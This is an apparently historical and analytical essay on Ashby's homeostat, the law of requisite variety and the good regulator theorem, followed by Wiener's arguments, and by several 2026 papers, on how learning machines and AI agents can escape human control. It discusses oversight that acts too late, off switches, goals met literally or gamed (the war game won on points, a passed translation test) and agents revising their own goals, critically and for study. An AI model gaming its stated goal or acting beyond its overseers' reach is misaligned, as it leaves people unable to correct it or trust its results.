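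Ashby printed 8 minutes and half a second for the last two rows, respectively, apparently because he multiplied by p where his own formulas divide by it. His formula for separate parts also gives too short a time, since half the remaining parts succeed each second and the slowest of a thousand will take about 11 seconds. These errors matter little compared with the time in the first row. Crystals show the same effect. A visible crystal could never form if billions of molecules had to fall into place at once, but it grows readily because they can join one at a time.

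For Ashby this ruled out a bigger homeostat as a model of the brain. He put the number of human nerve cells at ten billion, and wrote that people who had to wait for one setting to supply all their adult abilities at once would wait for ever. Cutting the system into separate parts would make it fast, but then the parts couldn't work together, as the tongue and teeth must in chewing. Skills can also be too connected, as when a learner driver mounts the pavement whenever he changes gear. Ashby proposed a system whose parts become independent for a while and then interact again, so that some can keep their settings while others go on changing.

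### What the machine could not do

The homeostat either succeeded completely or failed completely, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day. It also lost its old settings whenever it found new ones, so if it adapted to a second situation and then met the first again, it had to start from scratch. Ashby remarked that a child who learns two times three doesn't thereby forget two times two. He partly solved this problem by repeatedly switching a connection between two positions until the machine found settings that were stable in both. But finding a single arrangement that suits every situation takes centuries.

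The machine also lacked foresight. Ashby imagined a powerful spring that would drag the magnets off centre if they reached a certain position. The machine would do nothing to avoid that position, because its settings changed only after a magnet had crossed a limit.

Ashby wanted to copy the living brain, so he counted some of these failures in the machine's favour because animals fail in the same way. His examples were a pike that collides with a sheet of glass it can't see while chasing minnows, and a seven-year-old girl who felt no pain and had, when younger, leaned unconcernedly against a hot stove. These similarities are weak evidence that the machine worked like a brain, because any device that can't detect a kind of damage will fail to respond to it, whatever its mechanism.

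Ashby also claimed to have proved that living things must be ultrastable. The first part of the proof is sound. If a determinate system behaves in one regular way all day and in another the next morning, something in it must have stayed constant, jumped, and stayed constant again. But to reach a mechanism like the homeostat's, he adds that animals adapt by trial and error, which he defines as trials made only under irritation, each different from the last but no better. That may fit a rat that thrashes about on an electrified floor until it happens to press the pedal that stops the shocks. But some animals use what went wrong in the first attempt to guide the second, and the definition leaves them out, so the proof assumes much of what it was supposed to establish.

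Malapi-Nelson argues that Ashby contributed to the collapse of cybernetics by stretching the word "mechanical" to cover learning and adaptation, which later turned out to be hard to mechanise. The limits that Ashby found in his own machine give this view some support. They show that the homeostat was at best a model of one thing that minds do, which is to recover when an old way of behaving stops working.

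### What Turing proposed instead

In November 1946 Turing wrote to Ashby and advised him to do his experiments on the ACE, the computer Turing was designing for the National Physical Laboratory, "instead of building a special machine". The archive ashby.info describes the letter as the first contact between them. Turing wrote that the ACE could try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them in the way Ashby described, and that he had been hoping to make it do this. Nobody would have to redesign the ACE, because a computer that stores its instructions can imitate another machine if it has the right ones. *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, a history of the project, presents Turing as believing that he was building a brain, though his employers wanted something else.

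Ashby went ahead with the homeostat, but he doesn't seem to have disagreed with Turing in principle. In a later letter, summarised in the Archives Hub catalogue, he told Turing that the machine was finished and that he thought the ACE could imitate it. That seems right, since a programmer would need little more than the four equations, the limits and the list of settings. He may just not have wanted to wait for the ACE, which in 1946 existed only on paper.

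In the same letter Ashby praised Wiener's *Cybernetics*, and Turing replied that he had not read it yet. Two years before the book came out, they were already writing to each other about a machine that adapts by trial and error, so neither of them got the idea from it. Wiener called the homeostat's purposeful random search "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day".

### Machines that exceed their makers

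In 1948, Ashby speculated that a perfected homeostat might play deeper chess than the man who made it. *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952) directly addressed the objection that if a machine can only do what its designer built it to do, it seems unable to do better than the designer. Ashby went further in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956).

Roger Conant, who later edited a collection of Ashby's papers, connects the chess paper with an old argument for the existence of God, which assumes that nothing can show more design than its maker put into it. Ashby answers that a designer can build a machine to use information from its own experience. A chess machine that changes its play according to its results learns from its games as well as from its designer, so its environment also contributes to its design. Samuel's checkers program, which learned to beat Samuel,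 was soon a working example.

In the amplifier paper Ashby moved from chess to government. He thought people had built a civilisation beyond their understanding, and that no genius would rescue them, because tests had found nobody with an IQ above 200. But a workman who controls a thousand horsepower has about ten thousand times the power of his own muscles. Ashby calculated that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give a person an IQ of a million.

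Ashby's argument starts from the claim that chance can easily produce correct answers. A doodling child could write cos²x + sin²x = 1 by accident. The equation has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 signs, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so about 73 binary digits can encode it. If a molecule's left and right turns after collisions count as binary digits, then by Ashby's calculation the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation more than 100,000 times a second. The child isn't a mathematician, because he will write cos²x + sin²x = 2 just as readily. For Ashby, producing candidate answers takes no talent, and intelligence consists in selecting the right one.

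Selection can also happen in two stages. Someone who knows two plumbers and chooses one makes a one-bit selection. A secretary who then finds that plumber's number in a directory of 50,000 makes a selection of 15.6 bits, because 2 to the power 15.6 is about 50,000. A designer can likewise make a small selection by specifying what counts as an answer, and leave the larger one to a machine.

Ashby's example was an economy with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and at least £500 a year for every family. He proposed a machine that sends random changes into the economy until all these conditions hold. The combined system is at rest only when both the machine and the economy are, so it can settle only in a state that meets the conditions. The homeostat worked in the same way, making random changes until its magnets were centred. TIME's *Science* section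 compared the proposed amplifier with a bulldozer's engine, which amplifies its driver's muscle power.

The argument does defeat the objection that a machine can't outdo its maker. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Anyone who can multiply can check that two large numbers multiply to give a third, even if finding them would take a lifetime. So a designer can build a reliable test for answers he could never have found himself.

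But a machine that recognises the answer may still take too long to reach it. The air that spells out the right equation also spells out about 2⁷³ other strings, and the 1/p rule applies to all of them. Ashby considered this objection extremely important and devoted about half the paper to it, but his chess illustration was wrong. He gave each side ten men with six possible moves each, and counted 6¹⁰ possibilities at every turn. At a million possibilities a second, a machine would need nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for each side. But a chess player moves only one man at a time, so there are 60 possibilities at each turn and 60⁴, or about 13 million, over the four turns. The same machine would finish in 13 seconds. Ashby was still right that the number of possibilities grows extremely fast, since looking ten moves ahead for each side would take the machine about 10²²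 years.

Ashby replied that real problems have structure, which shortens the search. The machine can work on a model instead of the world, as Leverrier and Adams did when they found Neptune with pencil and paper. If small changes in a setting have small effects, it can sample a few values and skip the rest. Most usefully, it may be able to settle the parts of an answer one at a time. An answer with 1,000 parts and 100 possibilities for each has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, but if each part can be tested alone, the machine needs only 100,000 trials, which take little more than a day at one trial a second.

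This helps a great deal, but somebody must first have a good model for the machine to search and arrange the tests so that each part is judged separately. Ashby thought that social and economic problems would often break up into parts in this way, though he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately. The secretary's 15.6 bits likewise come from a directory that other people compiled. The more the amplifier relies on such knowledge, the less of its success comes from random variation.

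The homeostat's trial and error is also poorly suited to an economy, where a failed setting could take years of people's lives, rather than the few seconds lost to a failed setting of the magnets. The machine would also stop at any economy that met the three conditions, including one that ended unemployment by conscripting everyone without a job. The designer's first selection, though it may be small, therefore determines which economies the machine would accept.

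### An acting brain or a searching one

Andrew Pickering argues in *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) that Ashby and his British colleagues saw the brain as an organ for acting and adapting in a world that nobody can fully know, whereas symbolic AI treated thought as the handling of representations. The homeostat fits this reading well. It adapted to the glass fibre without any symbol for it, and Ashby described an animal and its surroundings as a single system that has to become stable as a whole.

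Asaro, by contrast, says that the homeostat embodied a model of goal-directed search that has become central in AI. Conant also says that the process described in the amplifier paper, generating possibilities and selecting among them, is very common in AI programs.

Pickering is more convincing about the machine of 1948, and Asaro about the paper of 1956. By then Ashby was describing problem-solving in general as a search through a set of possibilities. He also recommended searching in a model whose elements correspond to things in the world, which is representation in any ordinary sense. In *Turing, Ashby, and “the Action of the Brain”*, Greif objects to casting Turing and Ashby as the figureheads of two competing programmes, AI and cybernetics. Greif grants that Turing preferred computation and Ashby preferred physical, analogue models, but denies that these preferences map neatly onto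 symbolic AI and the approaches that stress a body in an environment. Turing's letter, in which he offered to run Ashby's adaptive process on a digital computer, supports this.

Asaro's claim that the model became central is easier to defend than a claim that AI researchers got it from Ashby. Ashby found the process in the biologist Herbert Jennings's account of Stentor, a single-celled pond animal. When irritating particles reach it, Stentor bends away, then reverses its water current, then contracts into its tube, and finally abandons the tube and swims off. Ashby also compared his selector with Darwinian evolution, so an AI researcher could have found the idea in several places. Researchers could also have got it directly from Ashby, because his amplifier paper appeared in *Automata Studies*, which Shannon edited with John McCarthy, an organiser of the Dartmouth meeting that Ashby also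 attended. McCarthy therefore probably knew the argument in the year AI got its name, though that doesn't show that he or anyone else at Dartmouth built a program on it.

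## The view that control depends on the regulator's range of responses

In his 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby went beyond the homeostat and worked out what any regulator needs, whether it is a thermostat, an animal or a government. His answer is the strongest case in cybernetics for treating a machine as a regulated system, because it makes control partly a matter of counting the regulator's possible responses.

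Ashby imagines choosing between two water baths by testing each for a day against similar disturbances. The first bath's temperature record rises and falls with whatever heat or cold reached it, while the second's is nearly flat, so nobody could tell from it what the disturbances had been. The second bath is better because a regulator's job is to keep disturbances from showing up in the quantity that matters.

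It can do this passively, like a tortoise's shell, or actively, like a fencer without armour who watches the opponent and parries each thrust. Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what the active kind can achieve.

### The law of requisite variety

Ashby sets out regulation as a table in which each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each cell is the resulting outcome. The disturbance comes first, and the regulator then responds. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always responds in the same way, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

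Suppose sunlight and draughts warm an incubator by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 5, and its cooler is either off or lowers the temperature by 3 degrees.

| Warming | Result with cooler off | Result with cooler on | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | Off, leaving 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | Off, leaving 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | Off, leaving 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | On, leaving 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | On, leaving 1 |
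| 5 | 5 | 2 | On, leaving 2 |

If the cooler is always off, there are six possible outcomes, and choosing the better response each time reduces them to three. No other rule or pair of settings could leave fewer than three, because an outcome appears at most once in each column. With two columns, each outcome can cover at most two of the six rows, so six rows need at least 6/2 = 3 outcomes. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes.

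Ashby usually measured variety, the number of distinct possibilities, in bits. Six disturbances have a variety of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, and two responses have log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The outcomes must then have at least

log₂ 6 − log₂ 2 = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

Ashby's slogan for the law was "only variety can destroy variety". The law is V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses), where V is variety in bits. Holding the incubator at a single temperature would take six responses.

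No new circuit or material could overturn the law, because it is a fact about how people can fill in a table. But it takes experiments to find out whether a given table describes a real machine.

Ashby admitted that the law is trite in simple cases. A photographer with twenty subjects that need different exposures obviously needs a camera with twenty settings. The law becomes more useful when nobody can list the disturbances. In one of his exercises, the crew on a ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. That comes to (log₂ 9)/5 + log₂ 50, or about 6.3 bits a second. If these controls are normally enough to keep the ship safe, then the disturbances that need a response, such as gusts, traffic and shoals, must normally amount to no more than 6.3 bits a second.

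The minimum depends on the assumption that no outcome repeats within a column. Thick insulation would break this assumption, because several amounts of sunlight would lead to the same temperature even with the cooler off. If each outcome can appear k times in a column, the minimum falls by log₂ k. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a short modern restatement, includes this reduction as a separate term for buffering.

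An off switch is the extreme case. Cutting the power to a lathe stops it whatever it was doing before, so one response gives the same outcome in every row. Ashby's law therefore doesn't imply that stopping a machine takes as many responses as the machine has behaviours. People need a wide range of responses to hold it to a particular result while it keeps running. To stop it only when it becomes dangerous, they must recognise the danger in time, and the switch must work.

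### Who sets the target

Ashby then adds a controller, who chooses the outcome that the regulator has to produce. A perfect regulator produces whatever outcome the controller chooses, regardless of the disturbances. So the better the machine regulates, the more control its owner has. This is the purest form of the expectation that a machine will stay a regulated system.

Ashby's law of requisite variety assumes, as he states openly, that "outside considerations" have already settled the goal. He is concerned only with how to reach it. A regulator with an ample range of responses and the wrong target satisfies the law completely, so the law can't be used to distinguish an obedient machine from an equally capable disobedient one.

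Ashby also applied the law to politics. He reckoned that Hitler's power of regulation over Germany was only one man-power, although people commonly said that Hitler had total control. Ashby left this claim for the future to test. A later chapter of his gives a reason to doubt it, at least as a claim about what a dictator can get done. A regulator can build another regulator with a greater capacity than its own, as with the intelligence amplifier. Likewise, a dictator with a million officials can regulate far more than a dictator alone.

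A person who delegates, though, no longer picks each response and has to rely on the delegates to pursue the same goal. The problem is worse with a capable machine, because the wide range of responses that helps it deal with the world also gives the person supervising it more possible disturbances to control.

### Why a good regulator must be a model

A wide range of responses is useless if the regulator picks among them blindly. Ashby covers this in a more general version of the law, which uses entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty in bits:

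H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H_D(R)]

H(E), H(D) and H(R) are the uncertainties about the outcome, the disturbance and the response. H_D(R) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. If a fixed rule gives one response to each disturbance, H_D(R) is zero and the formula has the same form as the simple law. If the regulator responds at random, knowing the disturbance does not help predict the response, so H_D(R) equals H(R), the bracket is zero and the responses remove no uncertainty. The bracket is the amount of information the response carries about the disturbance, and only that information can reduce the uncertainty about the outcome.

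By 1956 Ashby had proved that regulation requires information. Conant and Ashby (1970) went further in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They wanted to reassure engineers that modelling an airport's traffic before designing its control system wasn't a waste of time. They also hoped to found a "theoretical neurology", which would predict that a brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

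Their proof concerns a system with various states, a regulator that responds to them, and an outcome that depends on both. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. They first show that all the responses an optimal regulator makes to a given state lead to the same outcome. Suppose that outcome A happens 60% of the time overall and outcome B 40%, and that in one state the regulator sometimes produces A and sometimes B. If it always produced A in that state, the totals might become 70% and 30%, and the entropy would fall from 0.97 bits to 0.88, so the original regulator wasn't optimal.

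The second step applies when several responses to one state lead to the same outcome. The regulator can keep one of them and drop the rest without any loss. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state. Mathematicians call such a rule a mapping, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows it a model of the system.

That is much less than most people mean by a model. Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators don't follow such a rule, though they call these "unnecessarily complex". They also go through so many definitions of a model that, as they remark, it might seem possible to make their title true just by choosing the right one. Their measure of success is also odd, because it rewards predictable outcomes even when they are bad. For example, an airport where every plane crashes has an entropy of zero.

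*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* counts more than 1,700 citations of the 1970 paper, but says people still dispute whether the paper proves the claim in its title. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), calls the paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" he has seen on a mathematical paper. His main complaint is that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state. A device that just passes this state on as its response counts as a model, although it has worked nothing out. So does a device that responds to every state in the same way, if that is optimal.

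### Repairing the theorem

Wentworth first gives the regulator only some evidence about the state, and replaces the goal of low entropy with expected utility, the average value of the outcomes, which removes the problem of the predictable plane crashes. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it worked out how probable each state is and chose its response from those probabilities alone. But a device could behave this way without calculating any probabilities, if the right responses were wired in.

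His last version closes this gap by adding memory and a second piece of information. Suppose a navigator sees the stars at midnight and may keep only a short note until morning, when the captain names a port. If the captain always names the same port, the note only needs to give a heading. But the note has to record the ship's position if the captain might name any port, or the navigator will be unprepared for some orders. If the navigator can't be sure of the position from the stars, the note has to record how likely each position is.

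Wentworth proves that a regulator must store exactly these probabilities, in some code or other, under four conditions:

- It makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in stages, so that some has to be kept.
- It keeps as little as it can.
- The later tasks are varied enough that any two different states of knowledge would call for different actions in at least one of them.

This result is much closer to the 1970 title. Its conditions are hard to meet, because real machines make mistakes and carry useless information. But it explains why an all-purpose machine is more likely to need an internal model of its surroundings than a thermostat, which has only one task and can do it with a fixed reaction. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, from 2025, also extends the theorem to systems in which the same state and response can have different outcomes by chance.

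Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, take almost the opposite approach. They want a theorem that covers every good regulator, including simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model inside, so they treat the model as something an observer attributes to the regulator. They call a regulator good if there is some set of joint states of the regulator and its surroundings in which every state is acceptable and always leads to another state in the set.

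For example, suppose a heater warms a room by a degree a minute when on, the room cools by a degree a minute when the heater is off, and the heater switches off at 21 degrees and on at 19. In normal operation, the room is at 19 or 20 whenever the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 whenever it is off. An observer can therefore treat "on" as a belief that the room is at 19 or 20. Somebody with that belief would expect 20 or 21 after a minute of heating. If the sensor then reads 21, the heater switches off, and its new state stands for "20 or 21", which includes the correct temperature. The heater's supposed beliefs change much as a reasoner's would, except that the heater doesn't retain the exact reading, which the definition permits.

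Virgo and colleagues prove that a regulator is good in this sense exactly when an observer can interpret it as having such beliefs and acting on them to meet its goal. The theorem needs none of the strong conditions in Wentworth's version, but it applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, unlike the beliefs of a detective who rules out suspects with each clue. Because some models are as trivial as the doorstop's, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer must always begin by making a model.

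They connect their result with a 2025 paper by Richens and colleagues on extracting world models from agents trained on multiple tasks. A world model is an internal representation that can be used to predict what the surroundings will do. The connection with Wentworth's navigator is at least as close, since in both cases the variety of tasks gives a reason to expect a model.

### Knowledge without a mind?

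These results bring the picture of a machine as a regulated system closer to the picture of it as a mind. Even someone who wants only a regulator that works reliably across many tasks and under uncertainty has reason to expect a machine that stores what it has learned about the world and uses it later, which in a person would count as knowledge.

But this is a mind only in a limited sense. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) criticises people who use Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem to argue that machines can be conscious. It points out that the theorem gives a necessary condition for regulating well, not a sufficient condition for experience. A thermostat has a model of room temperature in the relevant sense, but nobody concludes that it feels warm. This objection seems right, and it would hold even for Wentworth's stronger version of the theorem, in which the machine stores probabilities.

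AI researchers disagree about how much they can use the theorem. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) builds on it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) doubts that it is of immediate use for neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. But the paper says that the theorem's definition of a model as a structural match was an important point of reference for its own definition. In this small but documented case, Ashby influenced AI research through the definition rather than the proof.

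### Ashby's law and AI agents in 2026

Several 2026 papers apply the law to AI agents. These are programs in which a language model (a system trained to predict text) chooses an action, such as running code or searching the web, receives the result and chooses again. An agent may take thousands of steps, so a person can't easily approve each one.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies Ashby's law to argue against relying on a single audit. An audit happens once, while a group of agents keeps producing new behaviour, so the audit can't supply a matching range of responses. The paper calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". A proof would require counting the kinds of misconduct that need different responses. If withdrawing the agents is an acceptable response to all of them, one response may be enough, and the audit's weakness is that it comes too late.

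The paper's more useful borrowing from Ashby is the essential variable, a quantity that a regulator has to keep within limits. A legal requirement can serve as one only if compliance can be measured and recorded, a rule turns the measurement into a decision, and the decision leads to action. A company could keep enormous logs and still fail to measure compliance if nobody could tell from them whether an agent had broken the law.

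*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for how companies should govern their agents, cites both the law and the 1970 theorem. It also reports practitioners' view that human review breaks down at the speed and scale of agents, so machines will have to absorb the variety while people set the limits and answer for the results. This is Ashby's regulator that builds a regulator, and it has the same weakness, because the law does not guarantee that the machines will respect those limits. As in the audit paper, the law serves as an analogy that helps designers look for places where a system has too few responses.

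In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who write about losing control of AI rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Ashby deliberately took the goal as given, but Chin and Chiodo's group count choosing and changing it as part of being in control. A person or group also needs requisite variety, subsystems whose goals fit the larger ones, and a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With these four conditions, rather than requisite variety alone, they can describe a machine that has plenty of responses but the wrong goal.

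Under their definition, people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, even if no AI is superintelligent. For example, if AI systems disrupted the food supply badly enough, people would lose control of whether they eat.

Chin and colleagues stretch Ashby's idea of variety to include physical power, how often a system can intervene, and whether it uses all the power it has. All of these matter for control, but Ashby's proof covers only distinct responses, and a very powerful brake is still one response. The three additions therefore don't have the mathematical certainty of his result.

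Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote the most ambitious of these papers, *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, whose title plays on Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. They turn six results from cybernetics into six principles for designing agents. They present requisite variety as a theorem, though without the assumption about columns, and derive from it that an agent's range of actions and its range of internal states must each at least match the variety of its environment.

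This looks mathematical but is hard to apply mathematically. A model that writes 1,000 word-pieces, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, can produce 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ different texts, which is about 15,600 bits of variety. By that count it has an answer for almost anything, yet agents with this range still fail because they choose the wrong text. Wang and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They write that an agent's ability to combine its tools is what counts, and that a very large range makes choosing harder. Counting possible outputs is then of little use to an engineer. The entropy version of the law would suit them better, because it measures how far the response depends on the situation.

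Wang and colleagues also change Ashby's idea of ultrastability. The homeostat's second loop changed the machine's settings but not the limits. In their version, the second loop can change the limits, so an agent that keeps failing may reformulate its goal or ask a human supervisor instead. But an agent that revises its own goal does a job that Ashby's theory reserved for somebody outside the machine.

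Recent authors seem to have gone back to Ashby's law rather than learned it through a continuous tradition. Wang and colleagues call cybernetics the "missing science" of agents and say that engineers arrived at their tool loops and memory stores by trial and error. *The CASE Framework* calls it the oldest and most under-exploited of its sources, and Chin and colleagues bring it in because the existing discussion lacks a definition. In *Requisite Complexity*, his commentary on the 1970 paper, James Crutchfield of the Santa Fe Institute similarly describes research on complex systems as a revival of Wiener's cybernetics. The 1970 theorem's central idea may have been in more continuous use in engineering. Virgo and colleagues say that control theorists took it up in 1976 as the "internal model principle", which engineers could have learned without reading Ashby.

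## Wiener's case that learning machines can escape control

Ashby assumed that somebody outside the regulator had already chosen its goal. Wiener came to think that choosing the goal was the dangerous part. By 1960 he was arguing that a learning machine can find unforeseen ways to reach its stated goal and act on them before anyone can stop it.

### From powerful people to learning machines

In 1947, when he was writing *Cybernetics*, Wiener was mainly afraid of what people would do with the new machines. Some people hoped that the better understanding of society they gained from cybernetics would outweigh the harm it did by concentrating power. Wiener called this "a very slight hope", in a passage that the historian Steve Heims quotes in his introduction to Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950).

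In 1949 *The New York Times* asked Wiener for an article on the coming machine age. According to John Markoff, a reporter for the paper, the Sunday editor disliked the first draft and asked for another, and then his department wanted to combine the two. By then Wiener was in Mexico, and he gave up the article rather than have people search his MIT office for the first draft. The second draft lay in the MIT Libraries until a scholar working on the philosopher Karl Popper found it in December 2012.

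Much of the article is about factories without workers, where a computer reads the gauges, works the valves and boilers, and checks the results. If owners kept valuing people the way factories then did, Wiener expected "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". He also warned that the machines will do what people ask, which may not be what people ought to have asked. His example was "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a father wishes for money and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener's second warning was that any independence people give to machines that learn brings "possible defiance of our wishes". He wrote both warnings eleven years before his best-known article on the subject, but they were in a draft in his files, so hardly anyone could have read them.

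Wiener was calmer in print. Dominique Dubarle, a French friar who reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948, had imagined a machine that would govern a state by predicting its people's behavior. Wiener replied in the 1954 edition of his book that such a machine was far too crude to take control by itself. The danger, he wrote, was that a few people might use it to control the rest, or that politicians might govern as narrowly as if a machine had designed their methods. In a 1952 paper he wrote that machines threatened people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes this with approval.

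Wiener argued that a machine that learns can escape its builder's control. In his 1954 edition, he distinguished a constraint, which the builder fixes permanently, from a preference, which experience can change. If the rules of chess are not built in as constraints, a chess machine that learns may turn without notice into a machine that does something else. He compared a decision-making machine that can't learn to the monkey's paw, because it carries out its instructions literally, and one that can learn to the genie in the bottle, who is not obliged to decide as his master would. This was still speculation, and Wiener thought it was too early for a chess machine that learned.

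By December 1959, when Wiener gave the lecture that became his 1960 article, Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned to beat him. Wiener had also moved far from his earlier view of the danger. In 1954 he advised readers not to take too seriously the foresight of Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who had imagined machines conquering mankind. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) warns that as machines become more capable, the catastrophe Butler foresaw "comes nearer and nearer".

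Wiener had also changed his mind about what learning does to a machine. He had earlier likened a learning machine to a genie that may decide for itself, but in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) he expects even a machine that learns to be as literal-minded as the monkey's paw. It pursues exactly the goal that people gave it and gets better at doing so with experience. This warning is more plausible than the earlier one because it describes something that Samuel had built.

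### What the checkers program did

A computer can't play checkers by following every possible path through the game. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, estimates that this would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries even at three choices every billionth of a second. His program therefore looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and scored the positions it reached. It picked the move that would turn out best if the opponent always chose the reply that was worst for the program.

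The score was a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces on each side. One way for the program to learn was to change the weights. Wiener supposes that the weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces might be 10, 3 and 2, or 9, 4 and 4. One move might gain two units of command and nothing else, while another gains one unit each of command and mobility, plus two pieces. With the first set of weights the moves score 20 and 17, so the program makes the first move. With the second set they score 18 and 21, so it makes the second. If the second set fits the record of won games better, the program switches to the second move without being told to.

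In Samuel's other method, the program stored the positions it met and their scores. Each stored score already reflected a three-move search, so if the program reached that position at the end of another three-move search, it was in effect searching six moves ahead.

Samuel reports that in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, the program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. Wiener gave the figure as 10 to 20 hours, which made the learning look slower than it was.

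Wiener drew a shakier conclusion from it, that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This is true of the program's moves, which Samuel couldn't foresee well enough to win. But he never lost control of anything outside the board. He could switch the program off, and he could change by hand the settings that decided how far ahead it looked.

Wiener concedes in *God and Golem* that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could beat his program again after a little more instruction and practice. Samuel reports in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that a much improved version still couldn't outplay the masters. The program is therefore poor evidence that a designer will be unable to stop his machine, though it is good evidence that he may fail to foresee what it will do.

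### The argument of 1960

Wiener disputes the common reassurance that only what people put into a machine can come out of it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. Ashby had already challenged the first claim with his chess-player that learns from experience. Wiener focuses more on the second. He accepts that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but argues that they may not understand it until long after it has finished its task. Similarly, a car may already have hit a wall by the time its driver has seen the wall and reacted.

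A machine that learns is harder to follow because it can learn at several levels. The simplest game-playing machine scores moves by a fixed rule. A better one revises the rule using past games. A still better one might work out which past games remain relevant, as a chess expert does when the fashion in openings changes. Wiener saw no definite limit to the number of levels engineers could add, and thought that as they added more, designers and operators would lose track of how the machine reached its conclusions. He expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time, though this level might keep rising.

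The next step owes the most to cybernetics. Human oversight is itself a feedback loop, so it needs information as well as the power to act. Wiener compares oversight without that information to locomotor ataxia, the loss of limb sense that he had used in *Cybernetics* to explain why some patients can't pick up a pencil. Their muscles may be sound, but Wiener thought the condition could be as disabling as paralysis. Similarly, someone with a working off switch may not know to use it until it is too late. Ashby's law is about whether a regulator has enough responses, but Wiener's point holds even when one response would be enough.

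The comparison also shows the limits of safeguards. In *God and Golem*, Wiener says he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells, unless it had a handle that let him take over when he found himself heading for a tree. The handle solves only the problem of paralysis, since he would still have to see the tree in time. He has a similar doubt about fail-safe devices. An engineer can design a pump to fail by emptying itself rather than by exploding, but only if they have foreseen the explosion.

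If people can't intervene in time, the outcome depends on the instructions they gave at the start. Wiener therefore wanted them to be sure that the machine's purpose is what they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". His most serious example is a machine that learns when to start a nuclear war. Its makers couldn't train it on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, so they would have to use a war game. If the game's definition of victory left out national survival, the machine might win on points and destroy the country.

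Even harmless goals can be hard to state. In *God and Golem*, Wiener proposes a test for machine translation in which one machine translates English into Danish and an independent machine translates it back. The result should be recognisably equivalent to the original. He calls the test necessary but not sufficient. Two machines that both left the English untouched, for example, would pass. He doubted that anyone could write complete rules for a good translation. He preferred to have an expert translator judge the machine's attempts, starting before the translation was finished, and teach it as a schoolteacher would. He wanted doctors to keep the same role in diagnosis. This advice is sensible when an expert has time to check the machine's work, but it doesn't help when people use a machine because it is faster than they are.

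Wiener also compared machines with slaves, though he took it for granted that slavery is cruel. A master wants a slave who is intelligent enough to be useful and always obeys, but Wiener argued that a slave can't be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. He thought that a clever Greek slave must often have controlled a duller Roman master.

Wiener's comparison of learning machines to slaves conflates two claims. The first is that a master who wants help with something he can't do himself must leave some decisions to the helper. This is convincing, and it was true of Samuel, who couldn't have improved his checkers program's play by dictating every move. The second is that the helper will use this freedom for its own purposes. Slaves had their own wishes, but Wiener gives no reason to think a machine would.

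### The bottle factory

Wiener's most down-to-earth example is a bottle factory. If somebody programs the factory for maximum productivity, Wiener writes, its owner may go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener gives no figures, so suppose each bottle costs 5 cents to make and nobody wants any more from today. The loss depends on how fast the factory works and how long the news takes to reach the owner.

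| Bottles a day | Days before the owner finds out | Unsold bottles | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 | 700,000 | $35,000 |
| 100,000 | 182 | 18.2 million | $910,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 182 | 182 million | $9.1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 18.2 | 18.2 million | $910,000 |

The off switch works in every case. The loss is the factory's speed multiplied by the time its owner takes to notice the problem, so if the factory runs ten times faster, the owner has to notice ten times sooner to keep the loss the same.

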